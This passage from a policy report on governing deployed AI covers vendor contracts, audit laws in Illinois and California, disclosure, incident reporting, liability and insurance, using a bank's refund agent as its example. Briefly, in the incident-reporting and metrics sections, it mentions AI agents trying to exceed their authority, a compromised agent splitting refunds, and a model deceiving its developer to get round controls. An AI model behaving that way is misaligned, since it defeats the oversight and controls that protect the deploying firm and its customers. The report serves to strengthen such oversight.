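| Known limits | Tasks, languages and situations in which the agent often fails | To send those cases to staff |
| Notice of changes | 30 days' warning of a new model, new tools or weaker safeguards | To repeat its tests before the change |
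| Incident notice | A warning within 24 hours of a suspected incident, then regular updates | To suspend refunds and search its logs |
| Right to pause | No penalty if the bank suspends the agent for safety reasons | To stop the agent without a dispute over fees |

The contract should define "change" broadly, because a vendor could keep the same model but give it access to another database, which may matter more to the bank than a new model would. The EU code similarly treats additional tools and further training as possible reasons for a developer to update its risk report.

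Thirty days may be too long to wait when the vendor has to fix a security flaw. The contract could let the vendor make an urgent change immediately, while the agent continues to answer questions but pays no refunds until the bank has repeated its tests.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents, but these reports go to the authorities, and a deployer may need to know sooner. A developer has up to five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after learning that its model was involved. In five days, a compromised agent could pay out $100,000 without exceeding the bank's daily cap of $20,000. The bank should also ask to hear about suspected incidents, because a supplier may take days to confirm one, as OpenAI did in July.

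A contract can't make a vendor disclose what it doesn't know. If the developer gives the vendor only a week's notice of a new model, the vendor can't honestly promise the bank 30 days' notice unless it can keep the old model running. The bank should ask to see the notice terms in the vendor's contract with the developer. If the vendor refuses all the bank's terms, the bank can still buy the agent to answer general questions and give it no access to accounts or payments.

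### Signs that an assessment has no force

An outsider can start by comparing the date of the assessment with the date a customer first used the system. In October 2026, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reported that some financial firms had deployed AI tools before setting up clear governance. When risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate them or challenge decisions, and adding governance afterwards left gaps in accountability, according to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The regulator did not say how many firms had done this.

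A late assessment can still be useful if the company is willing to withdraw the system. But by then the bank may have reassigned its refund staff and announced the agent to customers, so a problem that would have delayed the launch in January may lead only to a note in the register in March.

Another sign is that assessments never change a project. Suppose a bank has completed 40 assessments in two years without refusing, delaying or altering any project. If each assessment had an independent 10% chance of finding a problem that required a change, the chance of finding none in 40 would be about 1.5% (0.9^40). Teams may have fixed problems before they submitted their forms, which would be a good result. A reviewer can check this by comparing early project plans with the approved versions.

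The reviewer should also look for cases in which leaders overruled an assessment. A few are normal, since the chief executive may have good reasons. If the register shows no refusals or disagreements, the assessors have probably learned which answers their managers want.

The EU code offers a useful test for a single assessment by requiring a developer to state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for calling the risks acceptable would no longer hold. The developer must also describe how it decided to proceed and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. The bank could write that its approval lapses if the agent gains a new tool or issues false refunds at a higher rate than phone staff do. If the assessor can't name any result that would have changed the decision, the bank had probably decided before the assessment.

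The assessor's pay can also affect her judgment. If her bonus depends on release dates, she has a reason to call an unclear result good enough, even if she is honest. Paying her for finding problems might lead her to exaggerate small ones. A fixed salary and a reporting line outside the product team are safer. The head of customer service can keep a launch bonus if it depends on the system passing the agreed tests and the bank pays part of it six months after launch.

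### Costs, and what a small firm can do

All of this is expensive for a frontier developer. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the monitored work, and it reports that the new security standards have been very costly and have delayed its research. The bank would pay far less. If it spent $400,000 a year on two assessors, testing and audit time, it would use about 4% of the $9.9 million that the agent saves, not counting the cost of monitoring.

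Companies can often add this work to what they already do for computer security. The UK government's *Cyber Governance Code of Practice* asks companies to make both an executive and a non-executive director responsible for cyber risk, and to produce formal reports at least every quarter with agreed tolerances. The bank could add a page on AI to that report. The page might show how often AI agents tried to exceed their authority, how long staff took to suspend those agents, and which launches changed because of an assessment.

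A small firm can't fill four separate roles, and the EU code doesn't expect a small developer to. The developer may make one board member responsible for oversight, and the board can review the process periodically instead of relying on an internal audit department. A small deployer can adapt this arrangement.

Suppose the wholesaler with the invoice-paying agent has 15 employees. The owner decides what the agent may do, the bookkeeper can switch it off without asking, and the firm's outside accountant compares a sample of payments with invoices every quarter. Ten hours of tests before launch and an hour a month on the agent's records would take the owner and bookkeeper 22 hours in the first year. Neither of them should be solely responsible for both approving new suppliers and checking the payments.

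The wholesaler has little chance of negotiating special terms with a large supplier, but it can read the supplier's standard terms and the developer's system card, and prefer a product that lets customers choose when to move to a new model. It can also have the agent prepare payments for the bookkeeper to release. At a minute per invoice, 40 invoices would take her 40 minutes a day, and the agent could no longer send a mistaken payment on its own.

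## Audits, disclosure and liability

Companies have less reason to look for losses to others than for losses to themselves. In the earlier example, serious misuse of the bank's refund agent had an expected cost of $10 million a year to society but only $50,000 to the bank. Suppose $200,000 of extra testing each year would halve that risk. The tests would save society about $5 million a year, but the bank would recover only $25,000 of what it spent.

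Competitors, regulators, investors, courts and insurers can make those tests more valuable to the bank. But as of late 2026, most of the new rules apply only to a few frontier developers, and some don't take effect until 2028 or 2029.

### Voluntary commitments

A shared promise can help when several developers want to be more careful but each fears losing customers to the others. If they all delay risky releases by a month, none gains an advantage over the rest. But any of them can break or rewrite the promise.

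Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The earlier version had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that month that the new version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over competitors. The change is defensible because a careful developer that pauses alone may lose the lead to a careless one. But the new policy no longer requires a pause in a close race, when developers are most tempted to cut corners.

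Anthropic still paused some of its training in April and again in the summer. A pledge's wording is therefore an imperfect guide to what a company will do, though outsiders can cite it when the company acts differently.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised to match this, the news agency ANI reported. Such evaluators could see failed tests and how the company uses the model internally, which a team that receives only the finished model would miss. The promise is much less useful if the evaluators need the company's permission to publish criticism. Customers can check later system cards for the evaluators' names and for findings that embarrass the developer.

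Later that month, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the one-page accord, which commits them to four layers of control. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks the monitoring, an external auditor checks both, and a board committee reviews the audits.

The signatories met officials on 3 December to set dates, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they agreed to have minimum internal standards and will "aim" to have the board committee meet. Two months after the signing, the accord had produced mainly deadlines, and an auditor could start work a month before the company had standards to check. The milestones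 Reuters reported don't include any for embedded evaluators.

Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. However, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating several AI companies for possibly unfair or deceptive practices. If a company publicly promised an audit and never had one done, the FTC might try to treat the promise as deceptive. The agency couldn't use the accord against a company that ignored job losses or ordinary fraud, because the reported controls cover only hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that gain unintended access to systems.

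### The Illinois audit

Illinois is the third state, after California and New York, to impose safety and reporting duties on large frontier developers, and the first to require an independent audit every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect in January 2027, but the audits don't start until January 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

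A manager is less likely to skip a promised test if someone from outside will look for the results. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, which the act defines much as California's SB 53 does, and then follow it. The auditor reports on:

- whether the developer substantially complied;
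- any material deviations, and the reasons for them;
- the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to apply them;
- the audit's methods and any conflicts of interest.

The check on senior staff could be the most useful part. An auditor could ask whether the chief risk officer received the raw test results, whether she tried to delay a release, and who, if anyone, overruled her.

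The main weakness is that the developer writes its own framework. It could raise a capability threshold in March to keep its next model below it, publish the change with a justification within 30 days, and pass the audit in December because the auditor would be checking it against the relaxed standard.

The penalties are also small. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A developer with annual revenue of $50 billion takes in $1 million about every ten minutes. Such a developer would probably worry more about a published audit that lists serious deviations than about the fine, because customers and investors would read the audit.

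The act also protects some employees who report dangers or violations. An employee may know about a bad result missing from the files an auditor sees. A large developer must give the covered employees an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates on each investigation, and normally share the reports with its directors every quarter. The protection covers only staff responsible for handling critical safety incidents, so a salesperson who learned of a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

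### California's auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate auditors without requiring most companies to hire one. The office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework. The law gives a state agency until January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, which it calls independent verification organizations (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026).

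A company might hire an auditor because it expects a lawsuit. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The company can therefore show a court that it sought an outside opinion, but the audit doesn't give it immunity. This is a sensible compromise, although the clause refers to the audit taking place and not to its results. A defendant might mention the audit and say little about its findings, so the claimant's lawyer should ask for the whole report.

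The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors by January 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, according to the summary in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). People can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register.

The first Illinois audits may therefore begin a year before California's register exists, and possibly before California has published its criteria. The first auditors will have to work out many of their methods themselves. Other states and companies may copy those methods, whether or not they are good.

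### What an auditor can check without an agreed test

An auditor can't confirm that the risk of losing control of a model is "low", because there is no agreed way to measure it. But companies make many narrower claims that an auditor can check.

| What the company claims | What an auditor can check | What the audit can't settle |
|---|---|---|
| It tested this version before release | Dates, version, number of runs and safeguards in use | Whether the tests were hard enough |
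| The model is below the bioweapons threshold | Whether the results fit the threshold's wording, and whether another team gets similar ones | Whether the threshold is in the right place |
| Classifiers block dangerous requests | Whether they ran every day, and how many sample requests they missed | How they would handle a new kind of attack |
| The bank's agent can't refund over $20,000 a day | Whether the payment system refuses a larger total | Harms other than refunds |
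| The bank will need 66 fewer staff | Records of staff, workload and departures | Whether demand will grow as the bank expects |

A routine check of whether Anthropic's weapons classifiers ran every day could have revealed their eleven-month gap much sooner. At the bank, an auditor could routinely compare 150 randomly chosen refunds with their dispute records. If 2% of refunds broke the rules, the sample would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.98^150).

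A reader could still take the word "audited" to mean "safe". The auditor should therefore state which facts it verified and attribute the overall risk rating to the company.

### Who pays the auditor

Illinois and California both let the audited company pay its auditor, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. Illinois also bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other. These rules prevent crude bribery, but the developer still chooses its auditor every year. An auditor that earns all its income from five developers, at $2 million each, could lose a fifth of it if a harsh report led one of them to hire someone else.

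Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) describe an experiment with industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. They found that auditors whom the plants had chosen and paid systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit, when it was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants cut their pollution.

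AI audits would be harder to recheck because auditors have no instrument as simple as a pollution meter. But Illinois could assign auditors and collect their fees itself. Its law already makes large developers share the state's cost of running the scheme.

Jobs can put the same pressure on auditors as fees do, because many people who understand frontier models have worked for a developer or would like to. An earlier draft of AB 1405 barred an auditor from joining an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The summary of the final law mentions only a ban on seeking or accepting a job during the audit. A longer ban would make auditors more independent, but it might discourage some of the few qualified people from becoming auditors.

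Regulating auditors also costs money. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) put the cost of an earlier version of the bill at $5 million to $10 million a year. If 50 auditors registered and their fees covered the full cost, each would pay $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Small university groups and non-profits could not easily afford that, and they may be the auditors with the least to lose from criticising a developer.

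### Public reports

Disclosure can change a company's behaviour without a fine. Investors may sell their shares, customers may choose another supplier, or staff may ask why a rival reports fewer problems. They need to know which risks the company faces, how it deals with each one, and how the results compare with last year's.

The Hiroshima AI Process, which began among the G7 countries, has produced the first structured company reports on AI risk management. According to Saeri and colleagues, only 24 organisations reported in the first round, and reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare or verify easily. Version 2.0 of the questionnaire, released in May 2026, replaced open questions with structured ones. It has separate questions for developers, application providers and deployers, and covers agents and systemic risks.

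But version 2.0 has no question about which AI risks a company is exposed to, or which safeguard addresses each one. The bank could describe its committees, training and reviews without mentioning that its agent might pay thieves. Reporting is also voluntary, and nobody verifies the answers.

Partnership on AI found that companies described AI's effects on people in their ordinary reports almost entirely in words rather than figures. Some companies mentioned their published system cards but did not include the findings. An investor could learn from such a report that a developer tests its models, but not whether the latest model did worse than the previous one.

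Saeri and colleagues propose three tiers of compulsory topics:

| Tier | Who reports | Example for a large bank |
|---|---|---|
| Common core | All large companies | Cyberattacks that use AI |
| Sector | Companies in a sector that experts consider vulnerable to the risk | Fraud |
| Role | Companies whose role makes them responsible for the risk | Harm from several agents interacting, if the bank deploys agents |

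This would be much less work than reporting on all 24 risks in the MIT catalogue, and the bank couldn't leave out fraud just because a report on it would look bad. The sector tier would build on what companies already do, since those in more vulnerable sectors acknowledge more risks. But companies in sectors that experts judged "extremely vulnerable" to a risk still failed to acknowledge it 77% of the time.

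What companies must report depends largely on who assigns risks to the tiers. The bank in the example might not have to report on the jobs its agents replace. Job loss could belong in the common core, because AI may affect work at almost any large company. But if regulators let a committee of large employers decide, job loss may be left out of every tier.

A duty to report can also make documents longer without improving them. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues review earlier research that found American companies wrote more about cyber risks after the financial regulator issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the quality of the disclosures improved.

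Companies may object that disclosure helps attackers or competitors. This is a good reason to keep the details of a security flaw private, but the bank can still report that fraudsters target its agent and leave out how to fool it. American listed companies already publicly describe how they manage cyber risk.

### The climate comparison

Saeri and colleagues expect AI reporting to develop as climate reporting did. Companies at first reported their emissions inconsistently. Researchers collected the reports, a task force published a common framework in 2017, and some governments made reporting compulsory. Their best evidence that a mandate can change behaviour comes from Britain, which has required listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports since 2013. Those companies then cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers.

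The exact size of the cut is uncertain. Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues put it at about 18% in *Fighting Climate Change with Disclosure?*, an earlier draft of the study behind that figure. In *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, Jouvenot and Krueger also found a reduction, which they attribute to pressure from investors, competitors and other stakeholders.

Emissions were unusually easy to report because a company can measure them in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent and add up the figures from all its plants. Before 2013, outside verifiers had already checked the figures for many large European plants, and the public could look them up in a register. The British rule mainly put the company's total where investors would see it. Investors can compare that total with the previous year's, but they can learn very little from two AI developers that both call their misalignment risk "low".

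Some AI harms can be measured. The bank could report false claims paid per 1,000 disputes, attempts by the agent to exceed its authority, the time staff took to suspend it, and vacancies left unfilled because of AI. It would also have to report how thoroughly it checked. If one bank reviews every chat and finds 90 attempts, and another reviews a tenth of its chats and finds 9, the first will look ten times worse even though the underlying rates may be equal.

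Even a good unit can leave out part of the harm. In *The Effect of Mandatory Carbon Disclosure Along Global Supply Chains*, Deng, Hung and Wang (2024) studied 843 companies, 321 of which had to report under the British rule. The rule covered emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it bought, but not from its suppliers. The British companies' reported emissions fell, but their estimated supply-chain emissions rose by 4.3% relative to the comparison group, and their total emissions changed little.

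The evidence that companies moved emissions to suppliers is credible but not settled. Supply-chain figures are rough because data firms estimate most of them, so the three economists also checked suppliers' own direct emissions. They found an increase among the British companies' foreign suppliers. Jouvenot and Krueger found no change in supply-chain emissions, but their sample was narrower and included only companies that had already reported voluntarily.

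AI reporting could easily have the same gap. If the bank had to report only its own job cuts, it could keep all 600 service staff, replace an outside call centre with the agent, and report no job losses. A rule on jobs should therefore also cover the hours of work a company buys from suppliers.

The British case is a good argument for requiring companies to publish figures on harms they can count, but it gives much less reason to think that requiring written statements about misalignment would make models safer.

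### Incident reports

Companies can learn from incident reports even when they can't agree on a test. Suppose a trick fools refund agents in 1 of every 100,000 chats. A bank that handles 200,000 chats a month would see about two cases and might dismiss both as odd mistakes. If fifty such banks pooled their reports, they would have about 100 cases, enough for someone to recognise the trick and warn all of them.

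As of late 2026, it is mainly frontier developers who must report AI incidents. Developers of systemic-risk models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, and California requires reports to a state agency. Illinois gives developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident once they have good reason to believe one has occurred, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

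The Illinois definition is narrow. Most of the listed incidents involve death, injury or more than $1 billion in damage. The main exception is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Under such a law, OpenAI could have argued that it had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, because the known harm was far below that level. A definition that included any unauthorised entry into another organisation's systems would have covered the break-in.

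Deployers have even fewer places to report. European law requires financial companies to report major IT incidents to regulators. A 2022 American law will require many companies in critical industries to report cyber incidents, but the government had not implemented it by August 2026. Neither law is specifically about AI. If the bank caught its agent splitting refunds, it might have only the vendor to report this to.

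California and Illinois don't publish the incident reports that companies send them. Confidentiality makes companies more willing to admit failures, as it does with American pilots, who since 1976 have reported near misses to NASA rather than to the regulator that can punish them. But customers can't use secret reports to compare suppliers. Illinois will publish anonymised totals from 2029. Saeri and colleagues argue that confidential reports should supplement public ones, which seems right. The bank could give the technical details to a regulator and publish the number of incidents, their type and how many customers they affected.

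### Fines and lawsuits

The European Commission has much stronger powers than Illinois. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for the developer with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion, 1,500 times the Illinois limit for a first violation.

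A possible fine of that size makes it worth spending a lot on an assessment. But the Commission needs enough skilled staff to challenge the developer's evidence. The EU code also lets developers decide how much systemic risk is acceptable, so the Commission will find it easier to prove that a developer skipped a promised test than that it accepted too much risk. These powers don't give the bank any new duty to assess its refund agent.

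Companies can face lawsuits over harms even when they have no duty to assess risks. A company that expects to pay for a harm has a reason to prevent it, and a court can decide afterwards whether the company took reasonable care. Revised EU product liability rules, which member states had until 9 December 2026 to adopt, treat software, including AI, as a product. Under these rules, someone injured by a defective product can claim compensation without proving that the maker was careless. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025. In the United States, claimants mostly rely on ordinary negligence, product liability and consumer law. Baker Botts reports that a White House task force is considering how existing liability laws could apply to AI companies.

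Even with liability, a company pays for only part of the harm. Suppose a court would order the bank to pay the full $10 billion after serious misuse, but the bank can pay only $3 billion before it goes bankrupt. Suppose too that victims can prove the agent's role in only one case in five. With a 0.1% yearly chance of the attack, the bank's expected liability is 0.001 × 0.2 × $3 billion, or $600,000 a year. That is 12 times the $50,000 it expects to lose now, but still far below society's expected loss of $10 million. Halving the risk would save the bank about $300,000 a year, so the extra tests, which cost $200,000, would become worth buying.

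If the law required the bank to log the agent's actions, victims might prove the agent's role in four cases out of five, and the expected liability would rise to $2.4 million. Liability would do almost nothing about the 66 surplus jobs, though, because cutting them is generally lawful.

### Insurance

Insurance can turn the risk of a rare loss into a bill that managers see every year. If an insurer charges a bank $500,000 for a policy, or $350,000 if the bank caps the refunds its AI agent can issue and tests the agent every quarter, the head of payments can use the $150,000 saving to justify those controls before a loss occurs. The insurer also has a reason to check that the cap works, because it will pay if the cap fails.

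Insurers struggle to set such prices because they have few past claims and because many customers use the same models. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $10 million. If the losses are independent, the insurer can expect about ten claims a year, or $100 million. If all the companies use one model that has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once, the average annual loss is still $100 million. But a failure would bring $10 billion in claims at once, which could bankrupt the insurer.

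Some insurers have tried to avoid covering AI losses. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that several large American insurers, including W. R. Berkley and Great American, had asked regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for the industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. Other insurers sell specialised AI cover, usually with limits on how much they will pay.

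An insurance exclusion gives a bank more reason to prevent the losses it covers, since the bank can no longer pass them on to its insurer, but only if the bank knows about the exclusion. Exclusions can also leave victims worse off, because a small company without insurance may be unable to compensate them. A deployer should ask its insurer in writing whether its policy covers an AI agent's mistaken payments, a customer's stolen data, and harm to outsiders, since each may fall under a different policy.

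### Rules that don't fit the company or the test

Audits and reports take a larger share of a small company's revenue. A $2 million audit would take 0.4% of a developer's annual revenue if that revenue were $500 million, but 20% if it were $10 million. This is a good reason for revenue thresholds like the one in Illinois. However, a start-up with modest revenue can train a dangerous model. In Illinois, it would have to publish basic information and report critical incidents, but would not need an audit. A threshold based on what the model can do would match the danger more closely, though someone would first have to test the model.

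Companies also complain about having to satisfy many similar laws. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine considers the California, New York and Illinois laws substantially harmonised, so a developer can do much of the work once. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal rule that has equivalent audit and reporting requirements, if one is adopted. Duplicated work is therefore a stronger reason to align the laws than to have no laws at all.

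The danger that a law will preserve a bad test is harder to avoid. Suppose a law written in 2025 had required hacking tests with ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra later scored 100%. Developers would have had to keep running the test even though it could no longer distinguish Astra from a more dangerous successor. They might also have trained their models to do well on it. But if the law lets the developer choose both the test and the threshold, the developer can change them just before an unfavorable result.

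A law can instead specify what developers must measure and let the tests change. It might require them to measure whether a model can break into well-defended systems, using tests that an independent body chooses and replaces every year. When a developer changes a test or threshold, it should report the new model's results under both the old and new versions. If Anthropic had done this with its threshold for novel weapons, outsiders could have seen whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the earlier one.
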